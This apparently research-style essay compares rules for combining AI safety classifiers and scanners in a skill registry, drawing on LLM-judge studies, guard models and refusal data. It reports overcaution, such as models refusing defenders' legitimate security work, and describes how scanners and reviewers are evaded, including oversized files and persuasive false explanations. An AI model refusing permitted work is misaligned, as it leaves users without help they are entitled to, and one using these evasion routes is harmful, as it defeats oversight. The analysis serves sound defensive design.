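AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's summary page, gives an error of 14.8% for the majority and 2.8% for the veto. But the first figure comes from the original data and the second from the repaired data. On the repaired data, the veto lowers the error from the majority's 4.8% to 2.8%. The 4.4% comes from a separate test on held-out models, so it is only roughly comparable with the 14.8%.

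When no votes are missing, a veto by four is the same as requiring 11 "valid" votes. The two rules can differ when votes are missing. For example, a comment with ten "valid" votes, one "invalid" vote and three missing votes is accepted under the veto but rejected under the 11-vote requirement. Treating missing votes as acceptance worked well here because most comments were valid and most failures were formatting errors. It would be riskier in a registry, where an attacker might be able to make a scanner fail.

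### Vetoes by one, two or three judges

Requiring four objections for a veto gave the lowest maximum error, so requiring only one, two or three did worse on that measure. The 14 judges unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid comments, so a veto by any one judge would reject at most 42% of them. All 14 missed the same 26% to 29% of the invalid comments, so a single veto would catch 71% to 74%.

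| Objections needed | Invalid comments caught | Valid comments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71–74% | up to 42% |
| 2 or 3 | 31–74% | 4.5–42% |
| 4 | 31% | 4.5% |

Rejecting a comment after one objection would catch more than twice as many invalid comments as requiring four objections, but it could also reject over 2,000 more valid comments and lower the estimated share of valid comments to about 56%.

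No voting rule can catch the invalid comments that every judge accepted. If the judges erred independently and each caught 20% of invalid comments, all 14 would miss only about 4% of them, so their mistakes overlap.

Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find that four was the best number. They also used the labels to correct the estimates directly. If a judge accepts a share *v* of valid comments and catches a share *t* of invalid ones, and a share *g* of all comments is valid, then

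```
share the judge accepts = g × v + (1 − g) × (1 − t)
```

For example, suppose a judge accepts 97% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones. If it accepts 95.5% of a new model's comments, the equation estimates that about 93% of them are actually valid. The researchers fitted this equation to all the judges and models at once. With labels for five models, the largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2%, but without labels the method was off by up to 15.8%. A registry could use this approach to estimate how many of its skills are threats, but the estimate wouldn't show which ones to block.

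### A panel that rejects too much

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested seven judges from seven companies on 3,241 programs written by other models. A full set of tests, whose results the judges didn't see, showed that 19.6% of the programs were faulty. The most lenient judge rejected 10.5% of the programs, and the strictest rejected 52.6%.

The majority was right about 82.4% of all programs but only 62.1% of the 525 that split the judges four to three. In these close votes, it rejected 33.7% of correct programs and accepted 53.6% of faulty ones, compared with 7.5% and 39.1% in clearer votes.

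These rates imply that about 415 of the 525 programs were correct and 110 were faulty. The majority accepted 275 of the correct ones and 59 of the faulty ones, each over the objections of three judges. A veto by three would reject all of these.

| Result for all 3,241 programs | Majority | Veto by three |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs accepted | 264 of 635 (42%) | 205 of 635 (32%) |
| Correct programs rejected | 305 of 2,606 (12%) | 580 of 2,606 (22%) |
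| Accuracy | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| Estimated share correct (true share 80.4%) | 79% | 69% |

The veto would do worse than the majority on accuracy and on the measure that Jain and colleagues used. The majority underestimates the share of correct programs by about one percentage point, while the veto would underestimate it by nearly 12.

A minority veto also gives more influence to the judges that object most often. In this panel, those judges tended to be worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones. The three strictest classified between 58.5% and 73.7% of programs correctly, while the most lenient classified 87.2% correctly. Because the panel had only seven judges, Shu doesn't claim that strictness caused the difference.

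A detailed objection wasn't a reliable sign of a real fault either. In a sample of 100 wrong verdicts, wrongful rejections were as likely as wrongful acceptances to cite a specific, checkable claim. For example, the panel voted four to three to reject a correct program that used a short formula to count the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. One judge supported its objection with a mistaken derivation.

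Shu then let a separate signal, the result of running about 20% of each program's tests, overturn the majority in close votes. A correct program always passes these tests, but a faulty one may pass too. The override raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The published accuracy rates imply that, in close votes, wrongful rejections of correct programs fell from 140 to zero, while wrongful acceptances of faulty ones rose from 59 to 96. Using the tests alone would have been more accurate, at 87.6%.

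### Which way should the rule lean?

If the classifiers let too much through, the rule should require fewer objections to reject, and if they reject too much, it should require more. Which error is more common depends on the share of faulty items as well as on the miss rate and the false positive rate. The majority in Shu's panel looks lenient by its rates, since it missed 42% of faulty programs and rejected only 12% of correct ones. But there were four times as many correct programs as faulty ones, so it made more wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances.

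A registry should look at the items whose outcome would change. Requiring fewer objections is worthwhile if

```
newly blocked threats × cost ratio > newly blocked harmless items
```

For the seven-judge panel, a veto by three would stop 59 more faulty programs and reject 275 more correct ones. This would make the results worse if both errors were equally bad, but better if missing a faulty program were more than 4.7 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. A registry that worries mainly about ransomware might therefore want a veto even for a panel like this one.

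The same calculation applies to the 14 judges in *Beyond Consensus*. Compared with a majority vote, a four-judge veto catches about 53 more invalid comments and rejects at most 248 more valid ones. The veto is therefore better if missing an invalid comment is more than about 4.7 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. The true threshold could be much lower, because the majority also rejected some of the 248.

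A registry can't assume that all language-model judges are lenient. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges evaluated the same statements: Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. If any one of them could veto a statement, Gemini would have the most influence because it passed the fewest. A registry would need items with known answers, not just these pass rates, to determine whether Gemini was too strict or the others were too lenient.

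### One check against three judges

The studies by Jain and colleagues and by Shu counted objections without grading their severity, so they can't show whether one critical flag should outweigh several all-clears. A closer comparison is a fact-checking experiment in which a single check can overrule a panel of three judges.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) asked three judges whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. A majority vote identified 77% of the claims with conflicting evidence. Letting one "conflicting" verdict override the majority raised this to 89%, but accuracy on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted fell from 78% to 67%.

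How much such an override helps also depends on how common conflicting evidence is. In Xu's sample, 150 of 285 claims were conflicting, compared with 38 of 500 in the dataset's development set. With the development set's mix of claims, the override would have fewer wrong verdicts to fix and more correct ones it could wrongly change.

In this experiment, one dissenting judge can decide the outcome, but dissents aren't rated by severity. A "conflicting" verdict also isn't a security warning, so the figures don't predict how well a critical flag would work.

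### Overrides within one model

GLiGuard's overrides are closer to the registry's problem. With them, a predicted harm category or jailbreak strategy can change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe". The table gives the F1 scores that Zaratiana and colleagues measured on five sets of prompts, with and without each override.

| Signals used | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
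|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| With harm categories | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| With jailbreak strategies | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| With both | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

Nearly all the gains are on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain many plainly harmful or adversarial prompts. On the other three benchmarks, the average falls from 82.0 to 80.6 with the harm override and to 79.6 with both overrides. A service whose users send mostly harmless prompts could therefore lose more from these overrides than the overall average suggests.

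The harm override left the average score for classifying a model's answers unchanged at 82.7. It raised the score on HarmBench by 2.1 points and lowered the score on each of the other three benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

Some apparent false alarms may be mistakes in the benchmarks. For example, one request to find a hit man is labeled "safe". Others are real, such as a flag on a prompt that began by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions but only asked it to act as a marketer.

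One model produces all of these signals in a single pass over the text, so the harm categories aren't an independent check. The overrides also don't account for severity, so the results don't isolate the effect of critical flags.

### Requiring more confidence to clear a finding

Liu and colleagues used an override that depends on confidence. Their skill detector first runs a rule-based scanner and a set of language-model security tools. If either finds a problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviews the skill. Claude needs a confidence of at least 0.6 to confirm a vulnerability, but at least 0.8 for a "safe" verdict to overturn a finding from the rule-based scanner.

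The higher threshold protects against a model that misses a subtle attack or is misled by a harmless-sounding explanation. Liu and colleagues report that it cut the false negatives the model introduced by 23% on their validation set. That set had 200 skills, 63 of them vulnerable, and the complete detector missed 11 of the vulnerable ones. Even if the model caused all 11 misses, a 23% reduction would mean the threshold caught only about three more vulnerable skills. The model also gave inconsistent verdicts on 11 of the 200 skills across repeated runs, so a difference of three could be chance.

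The model's review still traded missed vulnerabilities for fewer false alarms. The rule-based patterns alone had 71.4% precision and 91.2% recall, while the complete detector had 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall. On the validation set, the complete detector raised about 15 fewer false alarms but missed about five more vulnerabilities.

Some patterns give more reason than others to protect a finding from being overturned. A command that downloads a script and immediately runs it is a fairly clear warning, but many harmless programs read environment variables. A registry could require high confidence to overturn the first kind of finding and less for the second. Liu and colleagues used the same 0.8 threshold for both, so their result doesn't show how much protection a critical finding should get.

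## What do the extra false alarms cost?

Suppose a registry runs the five independent classifiers of the running example on one million skills, of which 1,000 are threats.

| Rule | Threats caught | Harmless skills blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 942 | 78 | 92% |
| Critical override | 984 | 5,050 | 16% |
| Any flag | nearly all | 96,000 | 1% |

Because threats are so rare, about five in six of the skills that the override blocks are harmless.

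To choose between two rules, a registry needs to know how many extra false blocks it pays for each additional threat caught:

```
majority to override: (5,051 − 78) / (983.7 − 942.1)     = about 120
override to any flag: (95,983 − 5,051) / (999.7 − 983.7) = about 5,700
```

The first figure is also the break-even point, since the override did better than a majority vote if a missed threat costs more than that many false blocks. If a false block wastes $100 of a developer's time, switching from a majority vote to the override costs developers about $12,000 for each additional threat stopped, and switching from the override to the any-flag rule costs about $570,000. This jump doesn't show in the any-flag rule's overall average, which is only 96 false blocks per threat caught.

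If only 100 of the million skills are threats, the same rules give these results:

| Rule | Threats caught | Harmless skills blocked | Precision | Extra false blocks per additional threat, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 94 | 78 | 55% | |
| Critical override | 98 | 5,060 | 1.9% | 1,200 |
| Any flag | nearly all | 96,100 | 0.1% | 57,000 |

The number of false blocks hardly changes, but there are only a tenth as many threats to catch. If a registry deters attackers, its precision will therefore fall even if its scanners work as well as before.

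The majority rule's precision is high only if the classifiers make errors independently. With the correlation of 0.4 assumed earlier and 1,000 threats, the majority rule would wrongly block about 13,700 skills, and its precision would be 6%. The override would wrongly block about 15,600, with a precision of 5.5%, but that is only about 26 more false blocks for each additional threat caught.

### Safeguards that refuse more together than apart

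These calculations combine the classifiers' individual error rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether this works for their seven safeguards around a chat model. They used the any-flag rule and counted a refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model declined.

They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much.

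| What ran | Refused, of the 100 counterparts | Refused, of 400 from OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model only | 26% | 35% |
| Cautionary instruction only | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, predicted if they refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven, measured together | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60% is the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. It is lower than the 81% expected if the safeguards' refusals were independent, because they refused many of the same prompts. But the assembled system refused every prompt in that 60%, plus 23 more prompts that no safeguard had refused alone.

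Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to two safeguards that change the model's input. One adds an instruction that primes the model to refuse. The other makes four copies of the prompt, swaps 10% of the characters in each, and returns a response from the larger group, either refusals or replies. A model might answer a garbled prompt, or a normal prompt with a cautionary instruction, but refuse when the two are combined. Two other safeguards read the model's internal activations, which these changes have already altered.

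Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal this interaction, because each one then works on the original prompt. Scanners that all read the same unaltered files don't interact this way, so a registry can predict their combined false alarms from their individual verdicts on the same skills. It can't if one scanner reads another's report, as ClawHub's reviewing model does.

This test used Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small open-weight model from 2023, and a current system may refuse far less. A repeat on Llama-2, also from 2023, couldn't show whether the safeguards interacted, because Llama-2 refused half of the counterparts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts without any safeguards, and refused everything with all seven.

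### A threshold that held for only one set of texts

Alotaibi and Ahmed set every adjustable threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions. At those thresholds, one of the safeguards that read the model's activations blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

A threshold set to give a certain false positive rate will give that rate only on texts whose scores are distributed like those used to set it. General instructions seldom resemble harmful requests, but the harmless counterparts of those requests share their subjects and vocabulary. The safeguards may also have learned to recognise a text's source or subject. When comparing texts from two harmless collections, a similar safeguard ranked the text from one particular collection higher 87% of the time, but it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 64% of the time.

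A registry could have the same problem if it set its thresholds on popular skills and then scanned tools for testing network security. Suppose each classifier in the running example flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless skills as critical, but flags harmless security tools at 26 times that rate, or 2.6%. The override would then block at least 12% of those tools.

### One noisy classifier is enough

Under the critical override, the system's false positive rate can't be lower than the share of harmless items that its noisiest classifier flags as critical. If one of the five classifiers starts flagging 5% of harmless skills as critical while the other four stay at 0.1%, the override wrongly blocks about 54,000 of the million skills, up from 5,050. The noisy classifier flags 93% of those 54,000 as critical.

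Halving the noisy classifier's false critical flags would prevent about 25,000 of the override's false blocks, while halving those of all four other classifiers would prevent only about 1,900. A majority vote is much less sensitive to one bad classifier, because two others have to flag the same input. The noisy classifier would raise the majority vote's false blocks only from 78 to about 190.

Security teams see a similar concentration. In a survey of 307 practitioners, SANS and Anvilogic (2026) found that 66% of false positives came from detection rules supplied by vendors. Vendors' rules aren't necessarily worse, since a team may use more of them than of its own. Anvilogic also sells tools for building detection rules.

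A noisy classifier can be worth its false alarms if it catches threats that the others miss. If it catches none of those, giving it an override only adds false blocks, which can't be justified however much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm. The number of threats it flags doesn't show how many would otherwise have got through. In the test on Llama-2, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 harmful prompts, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the model would have refused nearly all of those 514 anyway.

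The results on Vicuna show how much a system can pay for such redundancy:

| What ran | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless counterparts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model only | 3.0% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2.3% | 83% |

The other six safeguards added 57 refusals per 100 harmless prompts, and the reduction in successful harmful requests was too small to distinguish from chance. But a second series of tests, with different harmful prompts, gave almost the opposite ranking. In those tests, 19% of harmful requests succeeded with the guard model, compared with 22% with no safeguards and 7% with the cautionary instruction. A registry should therefore test a classifier on several kinds of threat before concluding that it catches nothing new.

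### Analysts who stop reading alerts

Someone may have to check what a rule blocks. If each check takes 15 minutes, the majority rule in the first table would create about 255 hours of work, the override 1,500 hours and the any-flag rule 24,000 hours.

The best evidence on how such a workload affects people comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Their alerts can be even less precise than those from the any-flag rule. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks.

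Several surveys suggest that the problem is common and may be getting worse:

- Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, reports that 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who met them "very frequently" rose from 13% to 20%.
- Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the load at upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and says that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. At five minutes each, 3,000 alerts would fill an eight-hour day for 31 analysts.
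- Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a survey of 250 professionals whose teams left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Sixty percent said that an alert nobody had investigated later turned into a serious incident.

The last figure is a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that most ignored alerts were real attacks. Respondents blamed a lack of time or staff, which false alarms make worse but don't fully explain. Prophet Security, which ran the survey, sells AI tools for handling alerts.

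Hiring more analysts is difficult. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that a lack of skilled staff was the most commonly cited operational challenge, though only 14% of respondents chose it. Practitioners also complained of too many alerts that their tools don't link together. An override could create the same problem, because it treats each scanner's finding separately and may give reviewers no supporting evidence.

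Ignored alerts can cancel the override's advantage. Suppose a registry sends suspicious skills to reviewers instead of blocking them, and publishes any skill that nobody reviews in time. If reviewers check everything that the majority rule sends them and judge it correctly, they stop 942 threats. The override sends them 984 threats among about 6,000 skills. If they skip 28% of those skills at random, they stop about 708 threats. The override stops fewer threats than the fully reviewed majority rule once reviewers skip more than about 4% of what it sends them.

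The registry could instead keep unreviewed skills blocked. This would keep the threats out, but about 5,050 developers of harmless skills would also have to wait for review.

Automatic blocking avoids the wait for a reviewer, but Lemon found that only 13% of organisations had fully automated their responses to threats, down from 16%. Lemon thought worries about false positives and disruption were a likely reason.

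### Users turned away from legitimate work

False alarms can weaken security by stopping defenders from doing their jobs. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that defenders sent to language models during a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright.

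| Type of work | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". They did so even when users explained that they were defending the system. The paper also points out that an AI agent may be unable to ask for clarification or human guidance in the middle of a task. A refusal that a person can resolve by spending a minute rewording the request could therefore leave an agent's task unfinished.

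These refusals came from the models' own safety training, not from a panel of classifiers. But classifiers that react to the same words would make the same mistakes, and an override would let any one of them stop the work.

For skill developers, a false block can mean lost users, delays and time spent on an appeal. None of these surveys has data from developers on those losses, so the $100 used above is only a placeholder. The true cost surely varies widely, since a hobbyist might lose an evening while a company might be unable to release an urgent security fix.

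### When low precision is acceptable

The strongest reason to tolerate false alarms is that some misses could be catastrophic. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false block, blocking is worthwhile even when only one in 10,000 blocked items is a real threat. The override's precision of 16% is far above that threshold, and even the any-flag rule is justified if the only other option is to block nothing.

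Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted this trade when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic expected many false positives but judged that misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, could be catastrophic. The broad block also let people use the model for other work while Anthropic refined the classifier. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

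Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar "safety margin" for cybersecurity. The classifiers block some probably harmless requests so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic's new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic could tolerate more false alarms because a less capable model responds when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5. But the loss to users can still be substantial. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests affected by the safeguards, in which Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A registry that rejects a skill usually has no weaker version to offer instead.

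The argument from catastrophe is also weaker than it first appears. The any-flag rule might be much better than no rule, but for a registry that already has the override, switching to it would add 5,700 false blocks for each additional threat caught. The switch is justified only if missing one of those threats does at least 5,700 times as much harm as a false block, and most malicious skills do not involve biological weapons. A false block also does more harm if it stops a defender from repairing a system, which lowers the cost ratio.

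Low precision may also be avoidable. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model. If the classifier still caught the same threats, its precision rose almost sevenfold. Anthropic says the classifier still generally triggers on dangerous requests but gives no miss rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the retrained version misses more of them. The company still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, including those from professional researchers.

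Nobody may ever know whether some blocks were mistakes. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes accounts that Anthropic closed without being able to establish what the researchers intended. One had asked for help with a grant proposal on modifying a virus, which could have been legitimate science. Anthropic acted because the researchers had also hidden where they were and what their work was for, which gave it a second reason for suspicion that a lone critical flag doesn't provide.

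## What should happen after a critical flag?

Closing an account is the most drastic response to a flag. A service can also log the flag and do nothing else, warn users, hold the item for a second-stage review, answer with a weaker model, or block the item. The override condition gives a different answer for each of these, because a response that costs harmless users less needs weaker evidence to justify it:

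```
odds of a threat × harm of the threat × share of the harm prevented > cost to a harmless user
```

The table applies this to one critical flag against four all-clears in the running example, where the odds of a threat are 1 to 1,440. The costs and shares are invented, except for the $100 cost of a false block, which was used earlier.

| Response | Cost if the item is harmless | Harm prevented if it is a threat | Harm needed to justify the response |
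|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | $0.01 | 1% | $1,440 |
| Warn users | $2 | 25% | $11,500 |
| Hold for second-stage review | $20 | 90% | $32,000 |
| Answer with a weaker model | $30 | 80% | $54,000 |
| Block | $100 | 100% | $144,000 |
| Suspend the account | $2,000 | 150% | $1.9 million |

Logging a flagged upload prevents a little harm because it helps the service trace an attack later. Suspending the account can prevent more than 100% of the upload's harm because it also stops the account's next uploads.

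The last column compares each response with doing nothing, but a registry that can hold a skill for review should compare blocking with holding. Blocking prevents only another 10% of the harm and costs harmless developers another $80, so it is better only if a threat would do more than about $1.15 million of damage. That threshold depends heavily on how good the review is, and would fall to $230,000 if the review caught only half of the threats.

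Some software registries already vary the response with severity. QGIS's *Security Tools* describes four automatic checks on plugins for QGIS, a free mapping program. A critical finding, such as a password written into the code, blocks downloads of that version until the developer uploads a clean one. Warnings and minor findings appear on the plugin's page but don't block it. One critical finding is therefore enough to block a version without a majority vote among the checks, and a false alarm blocks only that version of that plugin.

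### Sending the request to a weaker model

A chat service can pass a flagged request to a model that could do less harm with it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can do this. When a classifier declines a request, the developer's program receives a response that is marked as a refusal and lists the policy area that triggered the refusal. The program can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model.

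In its apps, Anthropic makes this switch automatically for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 unless the user turns it off. If it is off, a flagged message pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the message or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic also changed its billing for developers so that most fallbacks from Fable 5 add no token costs, which further reduces the cost of a false alarm.

OpenAI has used both rerouting and delay. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that resemble risky cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2 instead of the model the user chose. OpenAI also runs additional safety checks on some requests to later models, which can delay the response. Users who don't want to wait can retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

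An average can understate how much fallbacks disrupt some users. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* repeats Anthropic's early figure that classifiers triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. But evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Science questions made the system switch models mid-task. For a scientist, the harm from a false alarm may be much closer to that of a block.

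A hidden fallback does more harm than a visible one, because users can't work around a false alarm they don't know about. Anthropic at first altered Fable 5's answers without notice when it suspected distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised and said it would visibly send these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Visible safeguards may be easier for attackers to probe, since they can learn from the notices which wording triggers the classifier.

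### Acting against the account

Some services restrict an account after several flags. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews a user's activity. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's programming tool, reports that repeated flags can cause OpenAI to reroute all of a user's requests. The rerouting lasts until the restriction lifts or the user resolves the flags through a programme for approved security work.

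Several flags on one account may all have the same innocent cause, so they can be weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. A user who sends 1,000 requests a month would receive one false flag a month on average, with an 8% chance of three or more. A security professional whose work triggers false flags 26 times as often, as in the earlier example of security tools, would receive about 26. A limit of three flags would restrict nearly every such professional within a month. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offers these users a separate route to approval, but it helps only those who know about it and qualify.

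ClawHub gives publishers time to respond. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the registry checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing it. Strong enough signs can trigger an automatic warning with a deadline. If the signs are still as strong at the next scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. It excludes lower-confidence signals from this process.

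### A cheap check followed by a better one

Holding an item is a good response only if the service has the resources for a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the resources needed for that check in a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first check is a linear probe. As Claude writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes many internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The probe needs very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

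The system then works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while Claude writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, no other classifier runs.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the answer together with the user's prompt.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to stop the answer.

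One flag at any point stops the rest of the answer, so checking a long answer is like applying the any-flag rule to a separate verdict for every token. The probe uses a running average of its scores to keep an isolated spike from triggering a flag.

The system combines the first-stage probe's score with the second-stage classifier's, so the classifier can clear a mild alarm more easily than a strong one. The scores are on a log-odds scale, where zero means that the exchange is as likely to be harmful as harmless. Suppose the system stops answers whose combined score is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier still gives −3, the combined score is 0.85 and the answer stops.

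Anthropic compared this system with three others:

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier in the second row. Comparing the two-stage systems shows where most of the savings come from. In the third row, the small classifier costs a third as much as the larger one and reads all the traffic, while the larger one reads about 10% of it. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that total. A probe used as the first stage adds almost no cost and sends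 about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran in "shadow deployment", so it judged the traffic without affecting users. Of every million queries, it sent roughly 55,000 for a closer look and would have refused about 500. So the first stage can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

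This figure is a flag rate, not a measured false positive rate, because some of those 500 queries may have been harmful. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. But the rate for chemists or biologists could be far higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. The difference is smaller in the table, where the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both of the middle systems refused less than the final one. The probe mainly reduced the compute needed. The system with the probe doesn't seem to have been easier to attack, because testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the other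 two-stage system. With so few weaknesses, the difference in rates is uncertain.

The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers. On attempted attacks, its scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second, smaller external classifier's scores did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, even though both external classifiers use a full language model to read the text.

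### How ClawHub took away the power to block alone

ClawHub also moved from letting one scanner block a skill to having a reviewer weigh several findings. Under the February 2026 policy, ClawHub blocked any skill that Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model check, flagged as malicious. OpenClaw had VirusTotal rescan every active skill daily, and developers who thought a verdict was wrong could email to ask for a review.

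By May, a different scanner, the static analyser, could block a skill on its own. A public copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* from the middle of that month describes Code Insight's verdict as advisory. But if the static analyser found a malicious signature, ClawHub immediately blocked the skill and hid all of the publisher's other skills, including any new ones. An administrator could lift this hold after a false positive, but a skill whose own static scan still returned "malicious" stayed hidden.

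That policy multiplied the harm from a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless skills malicious, a publisher with 20 harmless skills has about a 2% chance of losing all of them. On average, the policy hides about 20 times as many of that publisher's skills as blocking only the flagged ones would.

By June, ClawHub described VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" and no longer let the static scan block a skill on its own. ClawScan, the registry's own review system, weighed both results with the other evidence, including any explanation from the publisher. By September, ClawHub had added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, which can't block a skill on its own either.

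The current version of ClawHub's *Security Audits* no longer lists VirusTotal or the static scan as evidence, although its instructions for testing ClawScan still mention a static scanner. None of these documents gives a reason for the changes, so we can't tell whether false alarms, missed threats or something else prompted them.

In Koc and colleagues' snapshot, 1,847 skills that VirusTotal had flagged still received a final verdict of "clean", so the reviewer's judgement matters. The February policy might not have blocked all of them, because many of the flags may have been only "suspicious".

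ClawHub still rejects a skill on one signal alone, the presence of a compiled Python file. It does this before A.I.G runs because A.I.G version 0.2.1 can't inspect these files, and it plans to continue until Tencent releases a fix. This is a sensible override, since an unreadable file is like a missing verdict and a developer can often upload the source code instead. OpenClaw also says it can place a listing or publisher on hold after some severe findings, but doesn't specify which scanner must report them.

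### Who may clear a critical flag?

The main objection to a reviewer like ClawScan is that it becomes a single point of failure. An attacker who can fool the reviewer can get a skill published no matter how many scanners flag it. If the reviewer also considers the publisher's explanation, an attacker can write a convincing false one.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the ClawHub registry hadn't blocked between February and May 2026. One, whose file size was inflated beyond the scanners' limits, got past both ClawScan and VirusTotal. Since both scanners missed it, this case doesn't show that a one-scanner override would have worked better.

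We can estimate the danger with the running example of one million skills and 1,000 threats. Suppose a reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the threats it sees and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless skills, independently of the five classifiers' errors.

| What goes to the reviewer | Skills reviewed | Threats stopped | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the override blocks outright | 0 | 984 | 5,050 |
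| Everything the override would block | 6,030 | 885 | 51 |
| Critical flags without a majority | 5,010 | 980 | 128 |
| Any flags without a majority | 96,000 | 994 | 1,040 |

In the second row, the reviewer can clear even a skill that all five classifiers flagged. The system then stops fewer threats than a majority vote with no reviewer, which stops 942. In the last two rows, a majority still blocks a skill outright and the reviewer decides only the remaining cases, so the system stops at least 942 threats even if the reviewer clears everything it sees.

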